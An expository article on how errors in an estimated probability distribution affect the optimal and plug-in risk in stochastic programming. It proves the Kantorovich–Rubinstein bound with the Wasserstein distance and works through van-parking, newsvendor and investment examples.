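# How errors in an estimated probability distribution affect the risk of the best decision: the Kantorovich–Rubinstein bound

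## The bound and its proof

In decision-making under uncertainty, the result of a choice depends on a quantity that is not yet known, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or next year's share prices. The usual method is to describe that quantity by a probability distribution and pick the option with the lowest expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. Stochastic programming is the branch of optimization that studies problems, called stochastic programs, whose objective or constraints contain expected values over an uncertain quantity.

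The true distribution is almost never available. An analyst estimates it from past observations, or deliberately replaces it with a simpler one because the exact expected values are too hard to compute. The option that is best under the substitute may not be best under the true distribution, and the Kantorovich–Rubinstein bound limits the resulting error. If changing the uncertain quantity by one unit changes the loss of each option by at most L units, then the substitution changes the lowest attainable expected loss by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how far probability must move to turn one into the other. Choosing the option that is best under the substitute raises the true expected loss by at most twice that amount above the lowest attainable. Both results follow from the easier half of a theorem that the Soviet mathematicians Leonid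 Kantorovich and Gennadii Rubinstein published in 1958.

### The decision problem

Write ξ for the uncertain quantity, which may be one number or a list of numbers, x for the decision, X for the set of allowed decisions, and ℓ(x,ξ) for the loss when the decision is x and the quantity turns out to be ξ. The definitions here follow Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a tutorial on decisions based on data. The risk of a decision x under a distribution P is its expected loss when ξ has the distribution P:

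R(P,x) = E[ℓ(x,ξ)].

The optimal risk v(P) is the lowest risk that any allowed decision attains under P:

v(P) = inf R(P,x) over all x in X.

The symbol "inf" (infimum) means the greatest lower bound, which decisions may approach arbitrarily closely without reaching.

Let P be the true distribution of ξ and Q the estimate. The decision-maker minimizes R(Q,x) to find the plug-in decision x̂ and expects a risk of v(Q). Because ξ follows P, the actual risk is R(P,x̂). If the decision-maker had known P, but not ξ itself, the risk would have been v(P). The excess risk of the plug-in decision is R(P,x̂) − v(P), which is never negative because no allowed decision has a risk below v(P) under P.

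The rest of this section uses one small example. A repair firm parks its only van overnight at kilometre x of a straight road 10 kilometres long, with a village at each end. The next call will come from one of the villages, so its location ξ is either 0 or 10. The loss is the distance the van must drive, ℓ(x,ξ) = |x − ξ|. The firm believes that the call will come from kilometre 0 with probability 0.6, but the true probability is 0.3.

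| Van parked at | Risk under the estimate Q | Risk under the truth P |
|---|---|---|
| kilometre 0 | 4 km | 7 km |
| kilometre 5 | 5 km | 5 km |
| kilometre 10 | 6 km | 3 km |

The risk is linear between these rows, so one of the two ends is always best. The firm parks at kilometre 0 and expects an average drive of 4 kilometres, but the actual average is 7. Had it known P, it would have parked at the other end and driven 3 on average. The optimal risks under P and Q differ by only 1 kilometre, but the excess risk is 4. The van can be in the wrong village even when v(Q) and v(P) are close, so the two errors need separate bounds.

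### How fast a loss may change

A function f of the uncertain quantity is Lipschitz with constant L if

|f(ξ) − f(ξ′)| ≤ L·‖ξ − ξ′‖ for every pair of values ξ and ξ′.

Here ‖·‖ is a norm, a measure of length; for a single number it is the absolute value. The smallest L that satisfies the condition is the function's Lipschitz constant, the most the function can change per unit change in ξ. On a graph, it is the absolute slope of the steepest line joining two points of the curve. The van's driving distance |x − ξ| has Lipschitz constant 1 wherever the van stands, because moving the call by one kilometre changes the drive by at most one kilometre.

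The loss can have kinks in ξ, as |x − ξ| does at ξ = x, but not jumps, because two points on either side of a jump can be arbitrarily close while the loss values stay apart, so no finite L works. The loss ξ² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line because it grows steeper without bound, but on the interval from −M to M the constant 2M suffices. The condition restricts only how the loss depends on ξ. The loss may depend on x in any way, even discontinuously.

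### The distance between the true and the estimated distribution

The Wasserstein distance starts from the idea of a coupling. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution of two quantities ξ and ξ′ such that ξ, looked at separately, has distribution P, and ξ′, looked at separately, has distribution Q. Two given distributions have many couplings, which differ in how the two quantities depend on one another. The Wasserstein distance W1 is the least average gap that any of them achieves:

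W1(P,Q) = inf E‖ξ − ξ′‖ over all couplings of P and Q.

In the standard picture of W1, Q is a heap of soil of total weight 1, and P is another heap of the same weight but a different shape. A coupling is a transport plan, which fixes how much soil goes from each place to each other place. The average gap is the plan's total work, weight times distance, and W1 is the least total work of any plan. Computer scientists therefore call it the earth mover's distance. W1 is finite whenever both distributions have a finite average size ‖ξ‖, and some plan always achieves the minimum, as Pflug and Pichler (2026) note in *Approximation of Multistage Stochastic Processes*.

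For the van, Q puts weight 0.6 on kilometre 0 and 0.4 on kilometre 10, and P puts 0.3 and 0.7 on the same two points. If a coupling draws the true call and the forecast call independently, they come from different villages with probability 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the average gap is 5.4 kilometres. The optimal coupling leaves in place all the weight that can stay and moves the surplus 0.3 from kilometre 0 to kilometre 10. Its average gap is 0.3 × 10 = 3 kilometres, so W1(P,Q) = 3.

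When ξ is a single number, nobody has to search through couplings. If F(t) is the probability under P that ξ is at most t, and G(t) is the same probability under Q, then

W1(P,Q) = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt,

the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. For the van, F equals 0.3 and G equals 0.6 all the way from 0 to 10, so the area is again 3. Vershik, in *Kantorovich Metric*, gives this formula for distributions on an interval and remarks that apparently nothing as explicit exists in two or more dimensions, where W1 remains the answer to an optimization problem.

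Unlike distances that only compare the probabilities of events, W1 accounts for how far apart outcomes are. If P puts all its weight on 5 and Q puts all its weight on 5.01, the two have no outcome in common, yet W1(P,Q) is 0.01. This is the right size for bounding risk, because a loss with Lipschitz constant L differs by at most 0.01·L between the two outcomes. Rare outcomes can still add a lot to W1 if they are far away. Moving a probability of one in a thousand over a distance of 10,000 adds 10.

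The distance Wp of order p is the p-th root of the least average of ‖ξ − ξ′‖ᵖ over all couplings. *Stability of Two-Stage Stochastic Programs Under Problem-Dependent Costs* (Peyrouset and Tran, 2026) uses Jensen's inequality to show that W1 ≤ Wp for every p ≥ 1. Each bound below therefore also holds, in a weaker form, with Wp in place of W1.

### The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem

The theorem gives W1 a second description, in terms of functions:

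W1(P,Q) = sup { E[f(ξ)] − E[f(ξ′)] } over all f with Lipschitz constant at most 1,

where ξ has distribution P, ξ′ has distribution Q, and "sup" (supremum) is the least upper bound. The cheapest cost of turning one distribution into the other equals the largest difference in expected value that any function of slope at most 1 can show between them.

The transport problem goes back to Gaspard Monge, who in 1781 studied the cheapest way to carry soil from an excavation to an embankment. Kantorovich stated it in general form in a short 1942 note, together with the dual problem and a test for whether a plan is optimal. In *L. V. Kantorovich and linear programming*, Vershik (2007) recalls Rubinstein telling him in the spring of 1957 that he had finally understood how the 1942 result yields a norm on measures, and how the optimality test becomes a duality between measures and Lipschitz functions.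 Kantorovich and Rubinstein published the theory the following year. Their proof covered distributions on a bounded region, and later authors removed the restriction. Other mathematicians, including Leonid Vaserstein and Donald Ornstein, rediscovered the distance without knowing of Kantorovich's work, so it has many names. Vershik considers the one now in general use, the Wasserstein distance, wrong.

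For the risk bound only one direction is necessary, namely that no Lipschitz function can show a larger difference than W1 allows. Let f have constant L, and take any coupling of ξ and ξ′. Then

E[f(ξ)] − E[f(ξ′)] = E[f(ξ) − f(ξ′)]

≤ E|f(ξ) − f(ξ′)| ≤ L·E‖ξ − ξ′‖.

The equality holds because E[f(ξ)] depends on P alone and E[f(ξ′)] on Q alone, so the way in which the coupling ties the two quantities together has no influence on the left-hand side. The last step applies the Lipschitz condition to each pair of values. Since the inequality holds for every coupling, it holds for the cheapest, where the right-hand side is L·W1(P,Q). Exchanging P and Q gives the same limit for the opposite difference, and therefore

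|E[f(ξ)] − E[f(ξ′)]| ≤ L·W1(P,Q).

The argument is also common outside optimization. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) states the same two-line argument as a lemma and uses it to bound the bias in a statistical estimate that draws on external data.

The converse, that some function of slope 1 attains the bound, is harder to prove and rests on the duality theory of linear programming. Kuhn and colleagues explain it through a haulage contractor who sets a price for soil at every location, buys it where there is a surplus and sells it where there is a shortage. The owner of the soil will accept the offer only if the price difference between any two places is at most the cost of carrying the soil between them. For W1, this means that the price function has slope at most 1. By the theorem, the best such prices earn the contractor as much as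 the cheapest haulage would have cost. On the van's road, the price f(ξ) = ξ achieves this, with an expected value of 7 under P and 4 under Q.

The hard half shows that the easy half cannot be improved in general if only the loss's constant L is known. For every pair P and Q, there are losses with that constant whose expected values differ by L·W1(P,Q), or by as close to it as one likes. By the optimality test, the difference is exactly L·W1(P,Q) when the loss changes at the full rate L along almost every route on which the optimal plan moves probability, either rising in the direction of travel every time or falling every time. With the van at kilometre 0, the loss meets this condition. The plan moves probability from 0 to 10, the drive gets one kilometre longer for each kilometre along that route, and the risk rises from 4 to 7, a change of exactly 3. With the van at kilometre 5, the drive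 first shortens and then lengthens by the same amount along the route, so the risk is 5 under both distributions. The bound of 3 is still correct for that decision, but it is not useful.

### From one decision to the best decision

Suppose now that for every allowed decision x the loss ℓ(x,ξ), as a function of ξ, is Lipschitz with the same constant L. Putting f(ξ) = ℓ(x,ξ) into the last inequality gives the bound for a fixed decision:

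|R(P,x) − R(Q,x)| ≤ L·W1(P,Q).

The step to the optimal risk is less obvious than it may look, because the best decision under P and the best decision under Q need not be the same, and in the van's case they lie at opposite ends of the road. It helps to put a name to the largest error over all allowed decisions:

D(P,Q) = sup |R(P,x) − R(Q,x)| over all x in X.

This is the problem-based distance between P and Q. Rachev and Römisch (2002), in *Quantitative Stability in Stochastic Programming*, made it the centre of their theory under the name of minimal information metric, since it uses no more information about the distributions than the given problem calls for. By the definition of D, every allowed decision x satisfies

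v(P) ≤ R(P,x) ≤ R(Q,x) + D(P,Q).

The left-hand side does not depend on x. Choosing x so that R(Q,x) is as low as possible therefore gives v(P) ≤ v(Q) + D(P,Q). The same argument with P and Q exchanged gives v(Q) ≤ v(P) + D(P,Q). Together with the bound for a fixed decision this proves the risk bound:

|v(P) − v(Q)| ≤ D(P,Q) ≤ L·W1(P,Q).

The risks under P and under Q can be drawn as two curves over X. If the curves differ by at most D at every point, their minimum values also differ by at most D, even if the minima occur at distant points in X. The proof therefore doesn't need to compare the two best decisions themselves. For the van, D is 3, reached at both ends of the road, L·W1 is also 3, and the optimal risks differ by 1.

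Kuhn and colleagues give nearly this argument. They assume that the estimate lies within a known W1 distance of the truth, bound the error for a fixed loss, and extend the bound to the optimal risk when all the losses share one Lipschitz constant. They describe this constant as the most by which the decision problem can amplify an error in the distribution. Rachev and Römisch prove the first inequality, the one with D, in a wider setting where expected values may also appear in the constraints. If expected values appear only in the objective, the constant in front of D is 1 and the inequality holds however far Q is from P. If they also appear in the constraints, an error in Q changes which decisions are allowed. The result then has a larger constant that depends on the problem, holds only for estimates close to P, and requires the set of allowed decisions to respond regularly to small changes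 in the constraint limits.

Either of the two inequalities in the chain can be loose. The step from D to L·W1 uses only the steepest slope of the losses. Take losses of the form xξ with x between −1 and 1. The risk of a decision is x times the mean of ξ, so D is the absolute difference between the two means. Two distributions with the same mean and very different spreads have D = 0, while W1 may be large. (D is strictly a pseudometric, because it can be zero for distributions that differ.) Rachev and Römisch accept this looseness deliberately. D is often too intricate to work with directly, so they replace the family of actual losses with a larger family that has the same analytical properties and a well-understood distance. If the shared property is a common Lipschitz constant L, the larger family consists of all functions with that constant, and the distance is L·W1.

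Since the proof uses no property of the decisions, x can be almost anything, such as a number, a production plan, or an entire rule for turning data into an answer. The 2026 paper *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent* uses a lemma of the same kind. There, the uncertain quantity is the mean of a normal distribution, its probability distribution is a Bayesian prior, and the decisions are estimators. The lemma shows that the lowest attainable average error is Lipschitz in the prior with respect to W1. The paper uses this to prove that its computed priors approach the least favourable prior, which makes the lowest attainable average error as large as possible.

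### The cost of acting on the estimate

The risk bound limits the error in the forecast of the optimal risk. The van showed that the excess risk can be larger. To bound it, let x₀ be the truly best decision, so that R(P,x₀) = v(P), and insert the risks under Q between the two ends:

R(P,x̂) − R(P,x₀) = [R(P,x̂) − R(Q,x̂)] + [R(Q,x̂) − R(Q,x₀)] + [R(Q,x₀) − R(P,x₀)].

The first and the last bracket compare the same decision under the two distributions, so each is at most D(P,Q). The middle bracket is at most zero, because x̂ is the best decision under Q. Hence

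excess risk ≤ 2·D(P,Q) ≤ 2L·W1(P,Q).

If no decision attains v(P) exactly, the same argument works with a decision whose risk is arbitrarily close to it. In the van example, the brackets are 3, −2 and 3, which add up to the excess risk of 4. The bound is 6, and without the factor 2 it would be 3, which is too low. The gap between 4 and 6 comes from the middle bracket, whose size is the margin by which the firm's chosen spot beats the truly best spot under the firm's own estimate. The wider this margin, the smaller the excess risk that an error of a given size can cause.

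A second derivation shows more directly where the 2 comes from. Let h(ξ) = ℓ(x̂,ξ) − ℓ(x₀,ξ) be the difference between the losses of the two decisions. The excess risk is the expected value of h under P. The expected value of h under Q is zero or negative, so the excess risk is at most the difference between the two expected values. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein inequality, that difference is at most W1 times the Lipschitz constant of h. Each loss has constant L, so h can have constant 2L if one loss rises at rate L where the other falls at rate L. The constant of h can also be much smaller. For example, suppose every decision has the same steep cost, such as 100·ξ for raw material that the firm must buy in any case. That cost raises L and changes the optimal risk, but it cancels out of h and so does not affect the excess risk.

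The constant 2 in the bound on the excess risk cannot be reduced. Suppose there are two decisions, with losses Lξ and −Lξ, and the estimated distribution puts all its probability on ξ = 0 while the true one puts it all on ξ = ε, where ε > 0. The distance W1 is then ε. Both decisions have risk 0 under the estimate, so the decision-maker may choose the first. Its true risk is Lε and the other's is −Lε, so the excess risk is 2Lε = 2L·W1. The optimal risk is 0 under the estimate and −Lε under the true distribution, a difference of L·W1, so the bound on the optimal risk is also exact here.

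The tie simplifies the example but is not essential. If the estimate is instead ξ = −δ for a small δ > 0, the first decision is strictly better under the estimate. The distance is now ε + δ and the excess risk is still 2Lε, so the ratio of excess risk to L·W1 is 2ε/(ε + δ), which approaches 2 as δ shrinks to 0. The ratio is this large because the two losses change with ξ in opposite directions at the maximum rate L, and because the estimate lies at the point where the preference switches, or very close to it. In many practical problems the losses do not change this way, and the excess risk is often far below its bound.

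Rachev and Römisch use the inequality with 2·D as a step in proving a further result, about where the plug-in decision x̂ lies. A low excess risk does not by itself put x̂ near x₀, since two distant decisions can have almost the same risk. They therefore assume a growth condition, a lower limit on how quickly the true risk rises as one moves away from the best decisions. If the risk rises at least like γ times the squared distance, then the squared distance from x̂ to the nearest best decision is at most 2·D/γ, so the bound on the distance itself shrinks only like the square root of D. Pflug and Pichler cite this body of work when they write that a small W1 also guarantees a small error in the optimal decisions, but the guarantee depends on such a condition.

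### One constant for all decisions

The bound for a fixed decision needs only the Lipschitz constant of that decision's loss. The risk bound needs one constant that holds for every allowed decision, because the decision used in the proof depends on the distributions and could be any of the allowed ones. Pflug and Pichler make this explicit by taking the largest Lipschitz constant over all allowed decisions.

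A single Lipschitz constant L for all decisions may not exist, even when each loss is Lipschitz. For example, an investor may take a position of any size x, long or short, in an asset that loses ξ per unit. The loss xξ has Lipschitz constant |x|, and no finite L is at least |x| for every x. If the true mean of ξ is 0, every position has risk 0 and v(P) = 0. If the estimated mean is 0.001, the estimated risk falls without limit as the investor takes larger short positions, so v(Q) = −∞, even though the distance W1 between the two distributions may be only 0.001. If the investor limits the position to |x| ≤ B, perhaps for unrelated reasons, L = B works for every position. The optimal risk is then −B times the absolute value of the mean, and an error of 0.001 in the mean changes it by at most 0.001·B.

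Sometimes the loss itself limits which positions can be best. Suppose holding the position also costs x²/2, so that the loss is xξ + x²/2. There is still no common constant, because x can be any real number. But if ξ has mean m, the best position is −m and the optimal risk is −m²/2, so both are finite. Suppose the true mean is 1. An estimate that shifts the whole distribution by 100, to a mean of 101, changes the optimal risk by 5,100, or 51 per unit of W1, and this ratio grows without limit as the shift grows. For estimates within distance 1 of the truth, however, the best position always lies between −2 and 0. Restricting x to that range changes neither optimal risk, and the bound then holds with L = 2.

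Rachev and Römisch use this device in their theorems. They measure D only over decisions in a bounded neighbourhood of the truly best ones, and compare the optimal risks within that neighbourhood. If the problem is convex in x, as the one with the holding cost is, the lowest risk within the neighbourhood is also the lowest risk overall for every estimate close enough to the truth. The constant L depends on P and on the size of the neighbourhood, and the bound holds only for errors below a certain size. The method does not help the investor with the unlimited linear position, because when the mean is 0 every position is a best one and no bounded neighbourhood contains them all.

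## A newsvendor who orders stock from a wrong demand forecast

The van had only two possible destinations. The newsvendor problem, the standard model of stocking goods before demand is known, allows any distribution of demand, and its errors are easy to compute by hand. A seller orders x units and then faces a demand of ξ. Suppose each unsold unit costs 1 and each unit short costs 3, so that

ℓ(x,ξ) = max(x − ξ, 0) + 3·max(ξ − x, 0).

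As demand rises, the loss falls at rate 1 until demand equals the order, then rises at rate 3. The Lipschitz constant is therefore L = 3 for every order, and the risk bound applies without any limit on x. *Beyond IID* (Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki, 2022) gives the constant for general costs as the larger of the two unit costs.

Let F(x) be the probability that demand is at most x. One more unit of stock goes unsold with probability F(x), which costs 1, and prevents a shortage with probability 1 − F(x), which saves 3. The risk therefore changes with x at the rate

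F(x) − 3·(1 − F(x)) = 4·F(x) − 3.

The expected cost falls while F(x) is below 0.75 and rises afterwards, so the best order is the 75% quantile of demand, the quantity that demand stays at or below with probability 0.75. For a shortage cost c_u and an overstock cost c_o, the quantile level is c_u/(c_u + c_o), called the critical fractile. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026) recall in *What is the Value of Censored Data?* that every optimal order is a quantile at this level. There can be more than one if demand never falls within some interval.

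### A forecast that is ten units too high

Suppose true demand is uniform between 0 and 100 and the forecast is uniform between 10 and 110. Moving every possible demand up by 10 turns the true distribution into the forecast. No transport plan can move demand by less on average, because the means differ by 10, so W1(P,Q) = 10.

The best order for the true distribution is 75. On average it leaves 28.125 units unsold and falls short by 3.125, so its risk is 28.125 + 3 × 3.125 = 37.5. The best order for the forecast is 85. Its risk under the forecast is also 37.5, because the loss depends only on the gap between order and demand, and the forecast shifts both up by 10. The optimal risks are therefore equal, although the risk bound allows a difference of up to L·W1 = 30.

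The seller orders 85 and faces the true demand. To find the excess risk, integrate the rate of change from the best order x₀ to the actual order x:

R(P,x) − R(P,x₀) = 4·∫ (F(z) − 0.75) dz, from x₀ to x.

Khanra and Soman (2013), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Newsboy Model*, derive this formula for general costs, with c_o + c_u in place of 4. For uniform demand F(z) = z/100 and x₀ = 75, so the integrand is (z − 75)/25 after multiplication by 4, and the excess risk is

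(x − 75)²/50.

An order of 85 has a risk of 39.5 and an excess risk of 100/50 = 2. The general bound on the excess risk, 2L·W1, is 60, thirty times the actual value.

The added risk grows with the square of the ordering error, so small errors add only a little risk, though not a negligible amount. Here an order 13% too high raises the risk by 5.3%. In the economic order quantity model, which balances a fixed cost per order against storage costs when demand is steady, the same relative error would raise the cost by only 0.8%. Khanra and Soman found that the newsvendor model is much more sensitive to ordering errors than the economic order quantity model. They also proved that ordering too much costs the same as ordering too little by the same amount exactly when the demand density is symmetric around the best order, as it is here. With bell-shaped demand and a critical fractile of 0.75, the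 density is lower above the best order than below it, so ordering ten too many costs less than ordering ten too few.

### Where the factor of thirty comes from

Part of the gap is a matter of constants. Let G be the cumulative distribution function of the forecast. Between the true best order of 75 and the plug-in order of 85, G lies at or below 0.75 and F lies at or above it. On that stretch F(z) − 0.75 is therefore at most F(z) − G(z), and the area between F and G over the whole line is W1. This proves that

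excess risk ≤ 4·W1(P,Q),

and the argument is the same when the plug-in order is too low. For general costs the factor is c_u + c_o, which is smaller than 2L unless the two costs are equal. The slope argument for the difference of two losses leads to the same number: between the two orders one loss rises at rate 3 while the other falls at rate 1.

That lowers the bound from 60 to 40. The rest of the gap depends on where the forecast is wrong. F and G enclose an area of 10, but only 1 of it lies between the two orders, and only half of that lies above the level 0.75. The remaining 9.5 comes from errors that do not affect the choice between 75 and 85.

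A forecast without such wasted error can cause the same excess risk at one-twentieth the distance. Suppose the forecast agrees with the true distribution except that it moves all the probability between 75 and 85 to 85. Then G stays at 0.75 from 75 up to 85, so every order from 75 to 85 is optimal for the forecast, and the seller may choose 85 again. The excess risk is again 2, but W1 is now only 0.5, so the excess risk equals the bound of 4·W1.

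### Cases in which the bound is exact

For the original forecast, which is ten units too high, the bound for a fixed decision is exact if the seller orders nothing. Every unit demanded is then a unit short, so the risk is three times the mean demand. It is 150 under the true distribution and 180 under the forecast, and the difference of 30 equals L·W1.

At an order of 75, the same error changes the risk by only 2, from 37.5 to 39.5. Demands below 65 move closer to the order, which lowers the loss by 10 for each and the risk by 6.5. Demands above 75 move further away at a cost of 3 per unit, which raises the risk by 7.5. Demands between 65 and 75 move from below the order to above it, which raises the risk by another 1. For any order x between 10 and 100, the change in risk is 32 − 0.4x, which is zero at x = 80 and negative for larger orders.

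The problem-based distance D, the largest change in risk over all orders, is therefore 30. But both best orders lie between 75 and 85, so restricting the seller to that range changes neither optimal risk. Within that range D is 2, and the bounds become 2 for the optimal risk and 4 for the excess risk. Rachev and Römisch use this localization in their theorems, and here it removes nearly all the slack in the bounds.

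The bound on the difference in optimal risk can also be exact. Suppose demand is certain to be 50 under the first distribution, while under the second it is 50 with probability 0.9 and 90 with probability 0.1. Moving a probability of 0.1 over 40 units gives W1 = 4, so the optimal risks may differ by at most 12. The best order is 50 in both cases, with a risk of 0 under the first distribution and 0.1 × 3 × 40 = 12 under the second. The bound is exact because all the probability that moves goes upward from the order, where the loss climbs at its full rate, and a demand of 90 is too unlikely to change the best order. This holds until the probability of 90 reaches 0.25. Above that, ordering 90 has the lower risk.

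The excess risk in this example is zero whichever of the two distributions is true. So very large, unlikely demands can raise W1 and the optimal risk without limit while the best order stays the same. Houda (2005), in *Using Metrics in Stability of Stochastic Programming Problems*, warns that for distributions with heavy tails, where very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore, bounds based on W1 become too high to support reasonable conclusions.

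### Mistaking sales for demand

Real forecasts are often wrong in one direction. A shop that has always stocked 60 units never records sales of more than 60. If true demand is uniform between 0 and 100 and the shop treats its sales as demand, its forecast is correct below 60 and puts the remaining probability of 0.4 at exactly 60. The distance between the forecast and the true distribution is W1 = 8, the average number of units by which demand exceeds 60, counting days when it doesn't as zero.

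The 75% quantile of this forecast is 60, so the shop orders 60 again. It expects a risk of 18 because it has never seen a shortage, but the actual risk is 42. The difference of 24 is exactly L·W1. The excess risk is only 15²/50 = 4.5, because the order is 15 units too low and the quadratic formula for excess risk applies.

Kumar and Mouchtaki show that when past stock never exceeded some level below the highest possible demand, more observations of the same kind cannot eliminate the worst-case excess risk, because demand above that level remains unknown. They studied a rule that first corrects the sales record with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for observations that are cut off. In their numerical setting with 50 observations, replacing one with a day of deliberately high stock reduced the rule's worst-case excess risk by about 23.5%, and replacing five reduced it by about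 61%.

### Demand density near the best order

The harm from a forecast error also depends on how likely demand is to fall near the best order. Suppose the true F differs from 0.75 by η at the plug-in order, and the density of demand around there is roughly f. The order is then off by about η/f, and the excess risk is about 2η²/f. For the forecast that was ten units too high, η was 0.1 and f was 0.01, so the excess risk was about 2. Halving the density would double the excess risk for the same η. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (Chen and Ma, 2024) bases its analysis on this relation, classifying demand distributions by how far an order can lie from the best one when F misses the critical fractile by a given amount.

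The extreme case is a gap with no demand in it. Let the true demand be 50 with probability 0.7 and 90 with probability 0.3, while the forecast gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The distance W1 between the two distributions is 0.05 × 40 = 2. Under the forecast, every order from 50 to 90 has the same risk of 30, so the seller may order 50. Under the true distribution, ordering 50 has a risk of 36, while the best order, 90, has a risk of 28. The excess risk is 8, or 4·W1, and the order is 40 units too small.

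Forecast errors add much less risk when demand is uniform, except in the worst case. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025) study, in a general setting, the largest excess risk over all true distributions within a small Wasserstein distance of the estimate. If the estimated problem has a single best decision and the loss is smooth enough in the uncertain quantity, the largest excess risk has no term proportional to the distance and is of second order. A bound linear in W1 is then far too loose for small errors.

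The newsvendor's loss has a kink where demand equals the order, so the excess risk can be proportional to the distance between the forecast and the true distribution. Suppose the forecast is uniform between 0 and 100 and the plug-in order is 75, but in the true distribution all the demand forecast between 65 and 85 falls at exactly 85. The distance between the two distributions is 2, the best order is 85, and the excess risk is 4. If only the demand between 70 and 80 is moved, to exactly 80, the distance and the excess risk both fall to a quarter of their previous values, so their ratio is still 2.

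No ordering rule can improve on that ratio in the worst case. Besbes and colleagues consider past demands drawn from distributions within W1 distance ε of the future one, and let the number of observations grow without limit. With the costs used here, they prove that the worst-case excess risk of the plug-in order lies between 2ε and 6ε for small ε. Using the factor c_u + c_o lowers the upper bound to 4ε. The lower bound holds for every rule that turns data into an order, including rules that guard against the worst plausible demand distribution. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) traces that approach to a 1958 newsvendor study by Herbert Scarf.

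### The newsboy of Rachev and Römisch

Rachev and Römisch use a newsboy as a running example of their theory, but define his loss differently. He pays r for each copy, sells copies at c and throws away any left over, and his loss is the negative of his profit, r·x − c·min(x,ξ). With r = 1 and c = 4, an unsold copy still costs 1 and a missed sale still forgoes a profit of 3. The new loss equals the old one minus 3ξ, the profit he would make if he met all demand with no copies left over. Each extra customer now reduces his loss by 4 while copies remain and by nothing after that, so the Lipschitz constant is the selling price, L = 4.

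The term −3ξ does not depend on the order, so the best orders and the excess risk are the same as before. The optimal risk is different, and so is the quality of its bound:

| Error in the forecast | Change in optimal risk, counted in costs (bound) | Change in optimal risk, counted in profit (bound) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demands 10 too high | 0 (30) | 30 (40) | 2 |
| A 10% chance of demand 90 missing | 12 (12) | 0 (16) | 0 |
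| Sales taken for demand | 19.5 (24) | 4.5 (32) | 4.5 |

In the case where the bound was exact, the optimal risk now does not change at all, because customers the newsvendor never planned to serve do not affect the profit. The tightness of the bound on the optimal risk therefore depends on how gains and losses are counted.

In the later handbook chapter *Stability of Stochastic Programming Problems*, Römisch explains that the newsboy wants an order that small errors in the distribution do not change much. Rachev and Römisch prove that the distance from any plug-in order to the set of truly best orders is at most a constant times W1, provided the estimate is close enough to the truth. They assume demand in whole copies, which makes the true risk piecewise linear, so it rises at a definite rate on either side of the best orders. In the example with demands of 50 and 90 and true probabilities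 0.7 and 0.3, each copy fewer than 90 adds 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 to the risk. Since the excess risk is at most 4·W1, the order can be wrong by at most 20·W1. At a distance of 2 this bound is 40 units, which equals the seller's actual error.

This proportionality does not hold for continuous demand. When true demand is uniform between 0 and 100, an ordering error of e costs e²/50, so the same reasoning gives only e ≤ √(200·W1). The forecast that placed all demands between 75 and 85 at 85 attains this bound, with an error of 10 at a distance of 0.5. At a hundredth of that distance, 0.005, the error can still be as large as 1.

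## An investment choice that reverses when the forecast barely changes

If demand is spread evenly around the best order, a newsvendor whose forecast is nearly right also orders nearly the right quantity, but an investor whose forecast is nearly right may still take the opposite of the right position. The investor again chooses a limited position x, here between −1 and 1, but ξ is now the asset's return, so the loss is −xξ. If the return has mean m, the risk is −xm. The best position is 1 when m is positive and −1 when m is negative, and the optimal risk is −|m|.

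Suppose the true mean return is 0.01 and the estimated mean is −0.01, with the two distributions otherwise identical. Shifting every return by 0.02 turns one distribution into the other, so W1(P,Q) = 0.02. The investor takes position −1 although 1 is best, which is the largest mistake the position limits permit. Yet the optimal risk is −0.01 under both distributions. The chosen position has a true risk of 0.01, so the excess risk is only 0.02, half of the bound 2L·W1 = 0.04 (here L = 1).

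If the two means are 0.0001 and −0.0001, W1 and the excess risk both fall to 0.0002, but the position still moves by 2. So L and W1 alone cannot give a useful bound on how far the decision moves. Such a bound must also depend on how much worse the other decisions are under the true distribution.

### How steeply the risk rises

Write S(P) for the set of truly best decisions. The growth function of the risk is

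ψ(τ) = min { R(P,x) − v(P) } over all x in X at distance τ or more from S(P).

ψ(τ) is the smallest excess risk of any decision at least τ away from every best decision. For the investor with a true mean of 0.01, the set of best decisions S(P) contains only the position 1, and ψ(τ) = 0.01τ for distances τ up to 2.

As under the quadratic growth condition described earlier, a bound on excess risk limits how far the decision can be from S(P). The excess risk of the plug-in decision x̂ is at most 2·D, where D is the problem-based distance. The distance from x̂ to S(P) is therefore at most ψ⁻¹(2·D), the largest τ at which ψ(τ) ≤ 2·D.

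Rachev and Römisch prove a more general version, in which the limit is

D + ψ⁻¹(2·D).

The additional D is for problems with expected values in the constraints. In these problems, x̂ may break a constraint under P, so the proof first replaces it with a nearby decision that satisfies all of them. The theorem also multiplies D by a constant for such problems. Like their theorem on the optimal risk, it applies to decisions in a bounded neighbourhood of S(P).

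They leave the shape of ψ open, so that the theorem covers steep and flat risks alike. The risk has growth of order k if ψ(τ) ≥ γ·τᵏ for some γ > 0 and all small τ. For small D, the limit ψ⁻¹(2·D) is then at most

(2·D/γ)^(1/k).

If 2·D/γ is 0.0001, the decision can move by at most 0.0001 under linear growth (k = 1), 0.01 under quadratic growth (k = 2) and 0.1 under growth of order 4. Mathematicians call a limit proportional to the error Lipschitz continuity, and a limit proportional to the error raised to a power below 1 Hölder continuity. The flatter the risk is near its minimum, the further the decision can move, but the excess risk stays below 2·D in every case.

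The investor's risk has linear growth, the most favourable order, but the position still flips because the growth constant γ is so small. With γ = 0.01 and D = 0.02, the limit on the change in position is 4, which is more than the whole range of positions. Since γ equals the true mean, the limit becomes weaker as the mean gets closer to zero.

### Best decisions that disappear

The growth theorem limits the distance from a plug-in decision to the nearest truly best one, but it does not imply that every truly best decision has a plug-in decision nearby. If the investor's true mean is 0, every position has the same risk, so all of them are best. If the estimated mean is 0.0001, the only plug-in decision is the position 1. That position is also truly best, so the distance limited by the theorem is 0, but the equally good position −1 is 2 away from the plug-in decision.

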